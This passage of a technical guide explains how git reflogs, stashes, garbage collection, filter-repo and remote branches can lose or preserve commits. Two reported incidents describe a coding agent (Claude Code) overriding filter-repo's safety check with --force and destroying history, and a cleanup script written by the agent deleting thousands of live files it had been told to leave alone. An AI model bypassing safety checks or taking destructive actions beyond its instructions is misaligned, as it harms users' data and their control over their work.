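That leaves `HEAD`'s log, which covers only commits that someone checked out or made in the current worktree. If a script creates a branch from a commit ID and nobody switches to it, the commit may be missing from that log. Linked worktrees are a more common problem, because each has its own `HEAD` and its own log. Suppose a coding agent commits E in a linked worktree, and the developer runs `git reflog` in the main folder. The output won't include E. While the worktree exists, the developer can still read its log from the main folder as `worktrees/<name>/HEAD`, a form that Git's worktree documentation describes. `git worktree remove` deletes that log. If the developer tidies up after the task by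 removing the agent's worktree and then deleting its branch, there may be no log entry for E left.

Git also doesn't log tags by default, although the comic from Wizard Zines describes the reflog as having every commit ID that a branch, tag or `HEAD` ever pointed to. Weig explains in *refs* that this is because tags aren't meant to change. In *tag* (2017), a proposal to log new tags, Weig noted that people expect git to keep a history of everything. Git now has a setting, `core.logAllRefUpdates=always`, that logs every reference under `refs/`. This helps if someone moves a tag with `git tag -f`, but not if they delete it with `git tag -d`, because git deletes a reference's log together with the reference.

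Servers normally use bare repositories, which have no working files, and git keeps no logs in these by default. Git's developers turned logging on for ordinary repositories because users kept discovering too late that they had forgotten to enable it. According to the commit message for that change, they left out bare and shared repositories because these had no easy way to remove old entries, and because logging could fail during a push if the user's personal details weren't valid. Gerrit's *Update docs for logAllRefUpdates* lists the same defaults for JGit, a version of git written in Java. So in the example, the server has no record that its `feature` branch ever pointed to D, unless an administrator turned logging on.

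Git also keeps reflogs local. `git push` doesn't send them and `git clone` doesn't copy them, so a new clone's log starts with the cloning. An agent working in a fresh clone in a temporary container can't use the developer's reflog to find E. Deleting the container also deletes the agent's own reflog and any commits the agent hasn't pushed.

### Stash entries

`git stash` uses the log as its main storage, while for most references the log is a backup. If the developer stashes the new paragraph in `README.md` and later stashes an edit to `app.py`, Git makes a commit for each. `refs/stash` points to the newer commit, and according to the `git stash` manual, the older one is only in that reference's log, as `stash@{1}`.

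A stash commit doesn't link to earlier stashes. Its first parent is the commit that was checked out when the stash was made, and its second parent is a commit that records the index. So `git rev-list --all` finds the `app.py` stash but not the one with the paragraph.

`git stash drop stash@{1}` deletes the log entry, which was the only thing protecting the paragraph. `HEAD`'s log doesn't list the stash commit, because `HEAD` never pointed to it. The manual warns that the "normal safety mechanisms" don't apply to dropped entries, so recovering one can mean searching git's unreachable objects. That search is unnecessary if the output of `git stash drop` is still in the terminal, because it includes the commit's ID. `git stash store` followed by that ID puts the entry back in the list. `git stash pop` also drops the entry after applying it, but keeps it if there is a conflict.

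Git renumbers the stashes after every drop. With three stashes, someone who wants to delete the first two might run `git stash drop stash@{0}` and then `git stash drop stash@{1}`. The second command deletes the original `stash@{2}` and leaves the original `stash@{1}` in place.

### When entries expire

Git removes old log entries when it runs `git reflog expire`, usually as part of `git gc`, its garbage collection command. According to the `git reflog` manual, it removes entries older than 90 days by default, or older than 30 days if their commits aren't reachable from the reference's current position. For `HEAD`'s log, Git counts a commit as reachable if any reference leads to it, since otherwise switching branches would make entries expire early.

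Both limits run from the date of the entry, which is when the reference moved. The date of the commit doesn't matter, and neither does the date when the commit became unreachable. This makes an old branch more fragile than a recent one. Suppose the developer commits E on 1 September, switches back to `main` the same day and doesn't touch `feature` again until 15 October. What happens next depends on the command:

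| Command on 15 October | Newest log entry with E's ID | Git may remove it |
|---|---|---|
| `git branch -D feature`, from `main` | 1 September, in `HEAD`'s log | at the next expiry run |
| `git branch -f feature D`, from `main` | 15 October, in `feature`'s log | after 14 November |
| `git switch feature`, then `git reset --hard D` | 15 October, in both logs | after 14 November |

Moving the branch writes a new entry with E as the old ID, which gives the developer another 30 days, but deleting it while on `main` writes no entry. The entries in `HEAD`'s log are 44 days old and had lasted only because `feature` still led to E. So the 30 days that Saidi mentions may already be over when someone deletes a branch they haven't used for a while. Even then, E doesn't disappear along with the log entry, because garbage collection has a separate waiting period for objects.

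The settings `gc.reflogExpire` and `gc.reflogExpireUnreachable` change the two limits, and either can be "never". Both can also be set for particular references, such as `refs/stash`. Stash entries never expire by default, which matters because the log is their only protection.

These limits don't apply if someone clears the logs by hand. Guides to shrinking a repository often include `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, which removes the entries for every reference in every worktree, including stashes. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* includes deleting the whole `.git/logs` folder in its method for removing a large file from a project's history. This is reasonable when the aim is to get rid of the old commits, but an agent that runs the same commands because a user asked it to free disk space also removes the protection from every deleted branch and older stash in the repository.

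## Garbage collection: when unreachable commits are deleted

When no reference or log entry leads to E any more, the commit stays on disk until garbage collection deletes it. This doesn't happen on a fixed date. A command has to start garbage collection, that run has to check for unreachable objects (in current versions, most runs don't), and E has to be old enough.

### What starts a collection

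Git usually writes a new object as a loose object, a separate file under `.git/objects`. Its housekeeping later combines loose objects into packs, which are files that hold many objects and store similar ones compactly. Housekeeping is mostly packing, but it also deletes garbage.

Commands that add objects, such as `git commit` and `git fetch`, finish by running `git maintenance run --auto`, which checks whether the repository needs housekeeping. Until early 2026, the `gc` task normally did this work. According to the `git gc` manual, that task starts automatically when a repository has more than about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs. It then does all the housekeeping at once, including deletion.

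Git 2.54, released in April 2026, changed the default strategy for `git maintenance` to "geometric" (GitHub, *Highlights from Git 2.54*, 2026). According to Git's configuration manual, the strategy setting also applies to automatic runs. Git's release notes for 2.56 list no further change. Older guides and some copies of Git's own manual for `git maintenance` still describe the previous default.

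Under the geometric strategy, Git tries to keep at least twice as many objects in each pack as in the next smaller one. An automatic run repacks when there are at least 100 loose objects, or when some packs need merging to restore that pattern. The threshold is much lower than 6,700, but an ordinary geometric repack doesn't delete any unreachable objects. To save time, it packs every loose object without checking whether it is reachable, so E ends up in a pack with the other loose objects.

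Git does check for unreachable objects when the merge would include every pack. Suppose a repository has packs of 8,000, 3,000 and 1,000 objects, and a fetch adds a pack of 600. Since 1,000 is less than twice 600, Git has to merge those two, making 1,600. The pack of 3,000 is less than twice 1,600, so it joins them, making 4,600. The pack of 8,000 is less than twice 4,600, so it joins too. Git therefore does a full repack and looks for unreachable objects. If the largest pack had held 10,000 objects, Git would not have merged it and would have deleted nothing.

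Patrick Steinhardt (2025), who wrote the strategy, acknowledged on Git's mailing list that a repository has to gain a significant portion of new objects before Git prunes any. He suggested adding a time-based trigger later. For now, an unreachable commit can last for months in a repository with little activity. The login-page repository, with sixteen objects, wouldn't reach any of the thresholds. Old log entries can also outlast their limits, because an automatic run removes them only when `HEAD`'s log has at least 100 expired entries.

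This isn't reliable, because `git gc` still does everything at once when run by hand, however few objects there are. In his proposal for the new default, *builtin/maintenance*, Steinhardt describes the change as a start on retiring that command, but it still exists, and many guides and scripts use it.

Running `git maintenance start` in a repository turns off the automatic garbage collection that follows other commands. It also sets up a background schedule that, by default, does only small tasks that don't delete data, so unreachable objects stay until someone runs garbage collection by hand.

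### One collection, step by step

Suppose no reference leads to D or E, and the developer runs `git gc`. Git does the following:

1. It removes log entries that are past their limits, by default 90 days, or 30 for unreachable commits.
2. It starts from every reference, every remaining log entry and the index, follows the links, and writes all the objects it reaches into a new pack.
3. It goes through the existing packs and loose objects. Any object that isn't in the new pack is unreachable.
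4. It compares each unreachable object's timestamp with a cutoff, by default two weeks ago.
5. It writes the objects newer than the cutoff, and everything they link to, into a separate "cruft pack".
6. It deletes the old packs and the leftover loose files. Unreachable objects older than the cutoff disappear with them.

GitHub's *Scaling Git’s garbage collection* (2022) describes most of this procedure in detail, though with only branches and tags as starting points.

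The timestamp in step 4 depends on how git stores the object, not on the commit's date. For a loose object, git uses the date of its file. For an object in an ordinary pack, it uses the date of the whole pack, and for an object in a cruft pack, it uses the date the pack records for that object. If there are several copies, git uses the latest date. So if the developer writes E on 1 September and a collection puts it into a new pack on 10 October, its timestamp becomes 10 October. An ordinary geometric repack has the same effect, so the new default often makes unreachable objects look younger than they are.

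Cruft packs let git keep these dates without storing each object in its own file. Before version 2.37, git kept each recent unreachable object as a loose file so that each had its own date. A repository with many such objects could become slow or even reach the file system's limit on the number of files. An ordinary pack wouldn't have worked, because all its objects share one date. When git has to write an object that is already in a pack, it only updates the pack's date, which would have renewed every other unreachable object in it. A cruft pack has an extra `.mtimes` file that stores a separate date for each object. If someone writes one of those objects again, git saves a loose copy with the current date and leaves the other dates unchanged.

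Step 5 can also save objects that are older than the cutoff. If E is recent and its parent D is old, git keeps both, because E would be useless without D. If only D is recent, git keeps D and deletes E, since D doesn't link to E.

### What keeps an object alive

An object survives an ordinary collection if any of these leads to it or applies to it:

- a reference of any kind, including tags, remote-tracking branches and anything else under `refs/`
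- `HEAD`, in the main folder or in a linked worktree
- a log entry that git hasn't removed yet
- the index, which protects staged files before anyone commits them
- a timestamp newer than the cutoff, on the object itself or on an unreachable object that leads to it
- a `.keep` file next to its pack, which makes git leave that pack alone
- the setting `gc.recentObjectsHook`, which runs a command and treats every object ID in the output as recent

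According to Git's manual, attaching a note to a commit with `git notes` doesn't prevent Git from deleting the commit. `ORIG_HEAD` doesn't prevent it either. A commit ID in a chat, an issue or an agent's session log can help you find the commit, but it doesn't stop Git from deleting it.

### How long a deleted branch lasts

Developers often say that git keeps the commits of a deleted branch for 30 days. Nothing in git measures 30 days from the deletion. With the default settings, the earliest time at which a collection can delete a commit is

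```
the latest of:   the time when the last reference to it goes away
                 the newest log entry that leads to it   + 30 days
                 the newest timestamp that protects it   + 14 days
```

The two waiting periods run at the same time. If the commit is not reachable from any reflog entry, the middle line does not apply.

The table uses commits D and E again. In the first three rows, the developer makes both commits on 1 September with `feature` checked out, then switches back to `main` the same day. In the other rows, a colleague made the commits, and on 1 September the developer only fetches them. "Deleted" means that both `feature` (if it exists) and `origin/feature` are gone. Nobody runs garbage collection before the date in the last column unless the row mentions it.

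| What happens | Newest log entry | Timestamp | `git gc` can delete D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, deleted on 3 September | 1 September | 1 September | after 1 October |
| Committed, deleted on 15 October | 1 September | 1 September | immediately, on 15 October |
| Committed, checked out again on 15 October, then deleted | 15 October | 1 September | after 14 November |
| Fetched, deleted on 3 September | none | 1 September | after 15 September |
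| Fetched, deleted on 15 October | none | 1 September | immediately, on 15 October |
| Fetched, repacked on 10 October, deleted on 15 October | none | 10 October | after 24 October |

The fetched commits have no log entry because `HEAD` never pointed to them and `origin/feature`'s own log is gone. The same goes for commits that a tool writes directly to a branch nobody checks out.

In two of the rows there is no delay. If the developer deletes the old branch on 15 October and runs `git gc` a minute later, git removes the expired log entries and, because D and E are more than two weeks old, deletes them in the same run. This mistake is easy to make because people tend to delete old branches and run `git gc` in the same tidying session.

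The 30-day rule holds after a reset, an amend or a rebase, and for a branch the developer has just switched away from, because the log entry is recent. That is probably why the rule seems reliable, but people usually clean up old branches, whose log entries are older.

### Removing the delay

Two commands together remove both waiting periods:

```
git reflog expire --expire=now --all
git gc --prune=now
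```

The `reflog expire` command clears the logs, and `--prune=now` makes git ignore the timestamps. Each is less destructive alone. If the logs are intact, `git gc --prune=now` still keeps everything they lead to. If someone clears only the logs, recent objects stay because of their timestamps. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* demonstrates the second case with an unwanted 5 MB file. The example removes every reference and log that leads to the file and runs `git gc`, but the file stays in the repository until `git prune --expire now` deletes it.

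Since version 2.50, `git reflog drop` can also discard a reference's whole log in one step, according to Git's release notes.

If `gc.pruneExpire` is set to `never`, garbage collection still moves unreachable objects into a cruft pack but doesn't delete them. Someone who has to prune can run `git gc` with `--expire-to`, which saves the pruned objects in a pack elsewhere. Either is an easy precaution on a machine where agents run git commands, as long as there is enough disk space.

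### `git filter-repo`

`git filter-repo` is a separate tool that rewrites a project's history, for example to remove a password or a large file from every commit. Unlike a rebase, by default it rewrites all references, including branches, tags and stashes. Then it deletes the old history. According to Ubuntu Manpages' *git-filter-repo*, a normal run ends with these commands:

```
git reset --hard
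git reflog expire --expire=now --all
git gc --prune=now
```

This is deliberate, because someone removing a password doesn't want the old commits to stay in the repository for another month. But none of git's usual ways to undo a mistake work afterwards. The tool leaves a file, `.git/filter-repo/commit-map`, that lists every old commit ID next to its new one, but the old commits are no longer in the repository.

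Because of this, filter-repo first checks about a dozen signs that the repository is a fresh clone, which should have a complete original elsewhere. If the check fails, the tool stops. `--force` skips the check, but the manual warns against using it routinely. filter-repo also skips the check if it has already run in the repository within the past day.

A run with `--refs main` is much safer because it rewrites only `main` and skips both reflog expiry and garbage collection, so the old commits stay for the usual time. It suits any rewrite that the user might want to undo, but it is a poor way to remove a password.

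### A backup branch that filter-repo rewrote

*How I recovered code that Claude lost*, by a developer who writes as buildersitch, describes a 2026 case in which a coding agent made a backup branch to protect a project and then ran filter-repo. The developer had built the project entirely with Claude Code, had never pushed it to GitHub, and had asked the agent to remove a file completely from the history.

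Claude Code created a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite`. It then ran a single filter-repo command to remove two paths from every commit and apply a script to each one. The repository wasn't a fresh clone, so the safety check blocked the command, and the agent overrode the check with `--force`.

Only 7 of about 32 commits remained, and the project's tests no longer ran. `main` and the backup branch both pointed to the same new commit. The agent noticed this itself and reported it as data loss before doing anything else. It blamed its decision to combine two filtering operations without checking how they would interact. It also correctly explained that a backup branch protects against a rebase or a reset but not against a filter-repo run on the whole repository.

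The backup branch was another reference to the same commits. Filter-repo moved it along with `main`, leaving the original commits without any reference. It then cleared the logs and pruned the objects. With `--refs main`, the backup branch would not have moved and all the original commits would have survived. A copy outside the repository would also have preserved them, and buildersitch now recommends making one.

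The project's files were recoverable because Claude Code logs its sessions, including the contents of the files it reads and writes and every shell command it runs. After a few hours of work with the agent, buildersitch had the files back, most of them complete, but not the history. Replaying the logged edits wasn't enough, because the log doesn't contain changes the developer made in an editor or the contents of files that shell commands produced as a side effect.

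Recovering the history took another three days and a new tool, `claude-code-replay`. The tool goes through the logged shell commands in batches, has Claude choose which ones to rerun, and runs those in order, including the original `git commit` commands. buildersitch tested it three times on each of three projects whose history was intact. Eight of the nine runs reproduced the files exactly, and the commit IDs also matched if the author and time zone settings were the same. Matching IDs are strong evidence that the history is right too.

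The recovery is impressive, but few projects could repeat it, because the tool works only if Claude Code created the whole project and the logs still exist. A project with years of human commits would have had no such record.

### Finding commits with `git fsck`

Losing the logs is much less serious if git hasn't pruned the objects yet. `git fsck` checks the repository's objects for damage, and it also lists "dangling" objects, which are unreachable objects that no other object links to. In the login-page repository, after the developer deletes both `feature` and `origin/feature`, the output looks like this:

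```
$ git fsck --no-reflogs
dangling commit E
```

`git fsck --no-reflogs` lists E but not D, because E links to D. Without `--no-reflogs`, git treats commits in the reflogs as reachable, so it omits E as long as `HEAD`'s reflog contains its ID. Running `git branch feature E`, with E replaced by its actual ID, restores both commits.

A commit in the list can still be deleted, so it is best to create the branch as soon as the right commit turns up. `git config maintenance.auto false` stops other git commands from starting a collection during the search.

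The search can be tedious in a busy repository because every amend and rebase leaves old commits behind. `git fsck` lists them with only a type and an ID, so the developer has to look at each one with `git show`. Files that someone staged but never committed appear as dangling blobs without their names. Unstaged edits and objects that git has already pruned don't appear at all, so `git fsck` couldn't have helped buildersitch.

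### Collecting while another process writes

The two-week delay is mainly there to protect other commands running at the same time. Git's *Cruft packs* explains that deleting unreachable objects immediately could interfere with them. The delay also gives people time to notice a mistake.

When the developer commits F, Git writes the new blob, tree and commit before it moves the branch, so for a moment no reference leads to the new commit. If garbage collection with `--prune=now` checks the repository at that moment, it can delete the commit just before the branch moves to it.

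Reusing an old object can also corrupt the repository. Suppose the second version of `login.py` is unreachable and a month old, and an agent writes a file with the same contents. Git already has the blob, so it updates the timestamp instead of saving another copy. If a garbage collection has already marked the blob for deletion, the agent's next commit will refer to a blob that no longer exists.

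Both problems are rare with the normal delay, because Git doesn't delete new objects or objects with a fresh timestamp. Git's manual says this isn't a complete solution but describes the remaining risk as low in practice. `--prune=now` removes most of the protection. This is riskier when several agents work in linked worktrees, because the worktrees share one set of objects. An agent that runs `git gc --prune=now` to free space in its own worktree may delete objects that another agent is writing.

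A lock prevents two maintenance runs from colliding, but it doesn't stop anyone from committing. Git's manual says that `git gc` doesn't take this lock in the same way as `git maintenance run`, and recommends `git maintenance run --task=gc` instead.

### When something other than git deletes the objects

These rules apply only to git's own commands. Other programs can delete the files in `.git`, including those that store reachable commits.

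This happened to a developer in September 2026, according to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data by working on copies and leaving the live files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a test copy of the project. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live project.

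The project's script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the cleanup script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it didn't cover the folders nested below them. The script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were live files.

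A junction is a pointer, like a branch. The script deleted what the 614 junctions pointed to. Removing only the junctions would have left the live project untouched.

The deleted files included those in the repository's `objects`, `refs` and `logs` folders. No git command was involved, so git didn't check for reachable commits, create a cruft pack or wait two weeks before deleting anything. The reflog was gone, and `git fsck` had no objects left to find. Only the index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, each with the ID of a blob that no longer existed. The developer could use those IDs to check whether a file recovered by an undelete program was the right version, but not to restore any contents. The developer had no copy of the repository on a server.

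## How a local branch, its remote-tracking copy and the server's branch differ

A copy on a server would have survived that script, because a server's repository has its own objects and references. It also makes deletion harder to reason about. Once a branch is on a server, "the feature branch" can mean any of three references:

| Reference | Full name | Where it is | What normally moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
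| `feature` | `refs/heads/feature` | developer's machine | commits, resets, rebases and pulls there |
| `origin/feature` | `refs/remotes/origin/feature` | developer's machine | fetches, pulls and successful pushes |
| the server's `feature` | `refs/heads/feature` | server | pushes from anyone with access |

According to *Git remote branches and Git's missing terminology*, people tend to expect only two branches, one on each machine. The name `origin/feature` refers to a local reference, although it looks like shorthand for the branch on the server. Programmers have no short name for the server's branch.

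Committing doesn't move `origin/feature`, even if the developer has checked it out. The developer can still move it with `git update-ref`, so Git's *Remote Branches* is slightly too strong in saying that you can't move remote-tracking branches yourself.

### The upstream, and what fetch, pull and push move

The connection between the three references is in the repository's configuration file:

```
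[remote "origin"]
    fetch = +refs/heads/*:refs/remotes/origin/*
[branch "feature"]
    remote = origin
    merge = refs/heads/feature
```

The `fetch` line maps each branch on the server to a remote-tracking branch. The plus sign lets git move `origin/feature` even after someone rewrites the server's branch. The last two lines make the server's `feature` the upstream of the local one. To compare the two, git uses the mapping to find `origin/feature`, its local record of the server's branch, and reads that without contacting the server.

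`git push -u origin feature` sets the upstream, and so does creating a local branch from a remote-tracking one. The upstream can have a different name from the local branch. After `git switch -c feature origin/main`, for example, the upstream of `feature` is the server's `main`, so `git branch -d feature` fails until `origin/main` contains the commits on `feature`.

Suppose a colleague has pushed a new commit, G, to the server's `main`, and the developer hasn't pushed E yet:

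- `git fetch` downloads G and moves `origin/main` from C to G. The local `main` stays at C, and no files change.
- `git pull`, run on `main`, does the same and then merges `origin/main` into `main`, which also moves to G. Run on `feature`, it leaves the local `main` at C, because a pull merges only into the current branch.
- `git push origin feature` sends E, moves the server's `feature` from D to E and then moves `origin/feature` to match. By default, git rejects a push to a branch if it would drop commits from that branch's history.

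`git push origin main` takes the server and the branch as separate arguments, with no slash between them. Before version 2.56, git interpreted `origin/main` in `git push origin/main` as a repository address, and `git branch origin main` created a local branch called `origin`. Version 2.56 treats both commands as likely typos and suggests a correction, according to Git's release notes.

Hord's *git-push branch confusion caused by user mistake* (2017) describes a related mistake that does reach the server. A user typed `git push origin origin/master`, and git created a stray reference on the server called `refs/remotes/origin/master`. The server's real `master` was unaffected, but the user worried that he had broken something and didn't know how to undo it. Deleting the stray reference by its full name would have been enough.

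### Out-of-date records

If the developer runs `git status` on `main` after the colleague pushes G but before the next fetch, Git prints "Your branch is up to date with 'origin/main'". The two local references do match, since both are at C, but the server's `main` is at G. The message reflects the server's branch as of the last contact, which may have been long ago. The same is true of the "ahead" and "behind" counts in `git branch -vv`.

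This command asks the server directly:

```
git ls-remote origin refs/heads/feature
```

`git ls-remote origin refs/heads/<branch>` prints the ID of the commit the server's branch points to now, or nothing if the branch doesn't exist. It changes no local reference. `git remote show origin` also contacts the server unless you add `-n`, which makes it use local records, according to Git's manual for `git remote`.

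A branch can exist on the server even if a clone has no remote-tracking copy of it, because a clone can be set up to track only some of the server's branches. A shallow clone, which downloads only recent history and is common in automated jobs, tracks one branch by default. If that branch isn't `feature`, `git branch -r` doesn't list `origin/feature` even when the server has `feature`.

### What each deletion removes

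Suppose the developer has pushed E, so all three references point to it, and is now on `main`. Each row of the table starts from that state, except one, where a different starting state is noted.

| Operation | Local `feature` | `origin/feature` | Server's `feature` | What still leads to D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git branch -d feature` | deleted | stays | stays | `origin/feature` and the server's branch |
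| `git branch -d -r origin/feature` | stays | deleted | stays | `feature` and the server's branch |
| `git push origin --delete feature` | stays | deleted | deleted | `feature` |
| `git fetch --prune` | stays | stays | stays | all three |
| `git fetch --prune`, after someone else deletes the server's branch | stays | deleted | already gone | `feature` |
| `git remote remove origin` | stays | deleted | stays | `feature` and the server's branch |
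| deletion on a hosting site | stays | stays | deleted | `feature` and `origin/feature` |

None of these operations exposes D or E by itself. The danger is in combining them.

`git push --delete` and a hosting site's delete button do the same thing to the server, but only the push also removes `origin/feature` from the developer's machine. Neither changes anyone else's clone. A colleague who fetched E earlier therefore still has it under `origin/feature`, and can put the branch back on the server:

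```
git push origin refs/remotes/origin/feature:refs/heads/feature
```

According to Git's manual, `git push` can delete a server's branch without a force option unless the server's settings forbid deletion. Unlike `git branch -d`, it doesn't check first whether the branch has been merged.

`git remote remove origin` deletes every remote-tracking branch for `origin`, along with its address and the upstream settings. This usually does little harm, because adding the remote again and fetching recreates the branches. But if the remote was a contributor's copy of the project, and the contributor has since deleted it, the remote-tracking branches may be the only references to the contributor's commits. `git remote set-url` is better for correcting a wrong address, because it keeps the remote-tracking branches.

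Switching to a deleted branch can also recreate it without its unpushed commits. Suppose the developer never pushed E and deletes `feature` with `-D`. Running `git switch feature` still works, because when no local branch has that name and exactly one remote does, git creates a new local branch from the remote-tracking one. The new `feature` points to D, so it has the same name and most of the same history, but it lacks E.

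### How D and E can lose every reference

In the following sequence, each step looks safe to the person who takes it:

| Step | Local `feature` | `origin/feature` | Server's `feature` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | E | D | D |
| 1. The developer runs `git push -u origin feature` | E | E | E |
| 2. The developer switches to `main` and runs `git branch -d feature` | none | E | E |
| 3. A colleague deletes the branch on the hosting site | none | E | none |
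| 4. The developer runs `git fetch --prune` | none | none | none |

At step 2, git allows the deletion because the upstream contains E, although it warns that `main` doesn't. The developer reasonably thinks of the server as the backup. At step 3, the colleague can't see that the developer has deleted the local branch. Perhaps the team has postponed the login page and closed its pull request (a request to merge the branch) without merging it. GitHub hides its delete button while a pull request for the branch is open, according to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, but the button returns when the request is closed, even if nobody merged the work.

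Step 4 removes the last reference to the commits. Pruning deletes a remote-tracking branch when the server no longer has a matching branch, without checking whether anything else leads to its commits. The server normally keeps the objects until its own garbage collection, so the commits may still be recoverable there, but neither repository has a reference to them.

By default, Git keeps remote-tracking branches after the server's branches disappear. The `git fetch` manual attributes this to a general policy of keeping data until someone explicitly throws it away. Many developers set `fetch.prune` because old remote-tracking branches clutter the output of other commands. Every ordinary fetch or pull then prunes them, so an editor that fetches in the background can carry out step 4 without anyone typing a command.

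Whether git deletes the local branch depends on the order of the steps. If the developer runs the pruning fetch first, the remote-tracking copy is gone, so `git branch -d feature` compares the branch with `HEAD` instead and refuses to delete it because `main` lacks E. If the colleague has deleted the server's branch but the developer hasn't pruned yet, `-d` still succeeds because it compares the branch with the outdated remote-tracking copy.

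After pruning, `git branch -vv` shows "gone" beside each local branch whose remote-tracking copy was removed. Some cleanup scripts delete all of these branches with `-D`. This is a bad idea because a branch can disappear from a server without anyone having merged it, as Nordgren pointed out when designing git's own cleanup option.

`git push --prune` works in the opposite direction from `git fetch --prune`. It deletes server branches that have no local counterpart, according to Git's current manual. If the developer deletes the local `feature` and then pushes all branches with `--prune`, git deletes the server's `feature` and `origin/feature` too.

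Two commands show what a pruning fetch would expose:

```
git remote prune --dry-run origin
git rev-list refs/remotes/origin/feature --not \
    --exclude=refs/remotes/origin/feature --all
```

The first command lists the references that git would delete. The second lists the commits reachable only from `origin/feature`, and just before step 4 it prints E and D. If the first command lists several branches, the second has to test them together. Running `git branch feature origin/feature` before the fetch keeps E and D.

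Recovering the commits afterwards is harder than with `git branch -d`, because a pruning fetch normally prints the deleted reference's name but not its commit ID. A script can add `--porcelain` to print the old ID as well. If the developer only fetched the commits, `HEAD`'s log doesn't have them either, and the best place to look is the clone of a colleague who hasn't pruned.

### Tags have no separate copy for each server

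Git stores a fetched tag `v1.0` as `refs/tags/v1.0`, next to the tags the developer made. It creates no `origin/v1.0`, so it keeps no record of which server the tag came from or where the server's copy pointed.

A fetch also brings in any tag that points into the history it downloads, but an ordinary push sends no tags. The developer has to push a tag by name or send them all with `--tags`, as GitHub's *Pushing commits to a remote repository* describes. The `--follow-tags` option sends only annotated tags that point into the history being pushed.

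Deleting a tag in one repository doesn't delete it in another. After a developer runs `git tag -d v1.0`, the server still has the tag, and the developer's next fetch will probably bring it back. If the developer deletes it on the server with `git push origin --delete v1.0`, colleagues who have the tag keep their copies, and the next one to run `git push --tags` puts it back on the server. Each copy also keeps the tagged commits reachable in that clone.

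Moving a published tag leaves people with different commits under the same name. If the developer moves `v1.0` from B to C and force-pushes the tag, a colleague who already has it keeps the old version, because an ordinary fetch doesn't overwrite it. Git's manual for `git tag` calls reusing the name "the insane thing" and recommends choosing a new one. Anyone who reuses the name has to ask everyone with the old tag to delete it and fetch again. `git rev-parse v1.0` shows which version a clone has.

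Pruning normally leaves tags alone, but `git fetch --prune --prune-tags` deletes every local tag that the server lacks, even tags created locally. Suppose the developer tags E as `login-draft`, doesn't push the tag, and then follows the four steps above. An ordinary pruning fetch loses no commits, because D and E are still reachable from the tag. With `--prune-tags`, or with `fetch.pruneTags` set, the same fetch deletes the tag too. Pushing `login-draft` to the server beforehand would prevent this.

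## What force-pushing or deleting a branch on a server destroys

Deleting a branch on a server can lose its commits. A force push can lose the same commits while leaving the branch in place, and the person pushing may never have seen them.

### The fast-forward rule

By default, `git push` moves a server's branch only if the move is a fast-forward, meaning the branch's current commit is an ancestor of the new one. Everything reachable from the branch before the push therefore stays reachable. For example, moving the server's `feature` from D to E is a fast-forward because D is an ancestor of E.

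Suppose a colleague adds F, some tests for the login page, on top of D and pushes it to the server's `feature`. The developer hasn't fetched since, and rebases `feature` onto `main`:

```
On the server

    A---B---C             main
         \
          D---F           feature

On the developer's machine

              D'---E'     feature
             /
    A---B---C             main, origin/main
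         \
          D               origin/feature
```

`git push origin feature` now fails because F isn't an ancestor of E′. It would have failed without F too, since D isn't an ancestor of E′ either, so a developer who has just rebased expects the error and is likely to force the push. But if the server were still at D, git would give the reason as "non-fast-forward". Here it prints "fetch first", which means that the server's branch points to a commit the developer's machine doesn't have.

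According to Git's manual for `git push` (2026), `--force` turns off the fast-forward check, the rule against moving a tag that is already on the server, and the protection provided by the lease option described below. It also applies to every reference in the push. If `push.default` is `matching`, for example, a plain `git push --force` pushes every branch that exists both locally and on the server, so an outdated local `main` would move the server's `main` backwards. `git push origin +feature` forces only `feature`.

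`git push --mirror` is even more dangerous. It force-updates all references and deletes any on the server that the local repository lacks. A fresh clone normally has one local branch, so a mirror push from it would delete all the server's other branches.

### Where D, E and F survive

If the developer runs `git push --force origin feature`, the server ends up like this:

```
              D'---E'     feature
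             /
    A---B---C             main
         \
          D---F           (no reference)
```

Deleting the server's `feature` would have exposed the same two commits, D and F. The push also moves the developer's `origin/feature` to E′, so the three old commits are now in these places:

| Commit | Developer's machine | Colleague's clone | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | in the logs of `feature`, `origin/feature` and `HEAD` | reachable from `feature` | stored, but no branch leads to it |
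| E | in the logs of `feature` and `HEAD` | never there | never there |
| F | never there | reachable from `feature` | stored, but no branch leads to it |

D and E are at no more risk than after any other rebase, and D′ and E′ contain the same changes. But nothing on the new branch contains the tests from F. The developer's only trace of F is a line in the push output, which gives the old and new positions of the server's branch and ends with "(forced update)".

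For now, the colleague's clone still has F. The next fetch moves that clone's `origin/feature` to E′ but leaves its local `feature` at F. `git status` then reports that the two have diverged, with 2 commits only on the local branch (D and F) and 3 only on the remote one (C, D′ and E′). Many people respond with `git reset --hard origin/feature`, which leaves F reachable only through the colleague's reflogs.

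`git pull --rebase` does the same with less warning. Git finds F in the log of `origin/feature`, so it treats F as a commit that somebody has since removed from the server's branch and doesn't replay it. The safer response is to give F a name on the server first:

```
git push origin F:refs/heads/login-tests
```

The colleague is the one who could lose work permanently, especially if their clone was temporary. Suppose the colleague is a coding agent that created commit F in a container and pushed it, and the container is now gone. The agent was right to push F, but after the force push the only copy is an unreachable object on the server.

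### `--force-with-lease`

`--force-with-lease` lets a push rewrite the server's branch only if the branch still points to the commit the developer expects. This is called a compare-and-swap. `git update-ref` makes the same check before changing a local reference if the caller includes the expected old object ID.

Even a plain force push includes a small check. Git sends the server the branch position it saw on connecting, and the server rejects the update if the branch has moved in the seconds since. `--force-with-lease` extends this check back to the last fetch, because Git compares the server's branch with the remote-tracking branch unless the developer gives an expected ID.

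In the example, `origin/feature` is still at D when the developer runs this:

```
git push --force-with-lease origin feature
```

Git expects D, finds F and rejects the push with the reason "stale info". F stays on the server's branch.

Now suppose the developer's editor fetched in the background a minute earlier. `origin/feature` now points to F, although the developer hasn't looked at it. The server's branch matches `origin/feature`, so the same command succeeds and drops F from the branch. Git's manual warns that the option "interacts very badly" with background fetches.

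The fetch does leave the developer with a copy, at least. After the push, `origin/feature@{1}` is F, and `git branch login-tests origin/feature@{1}` protects it.

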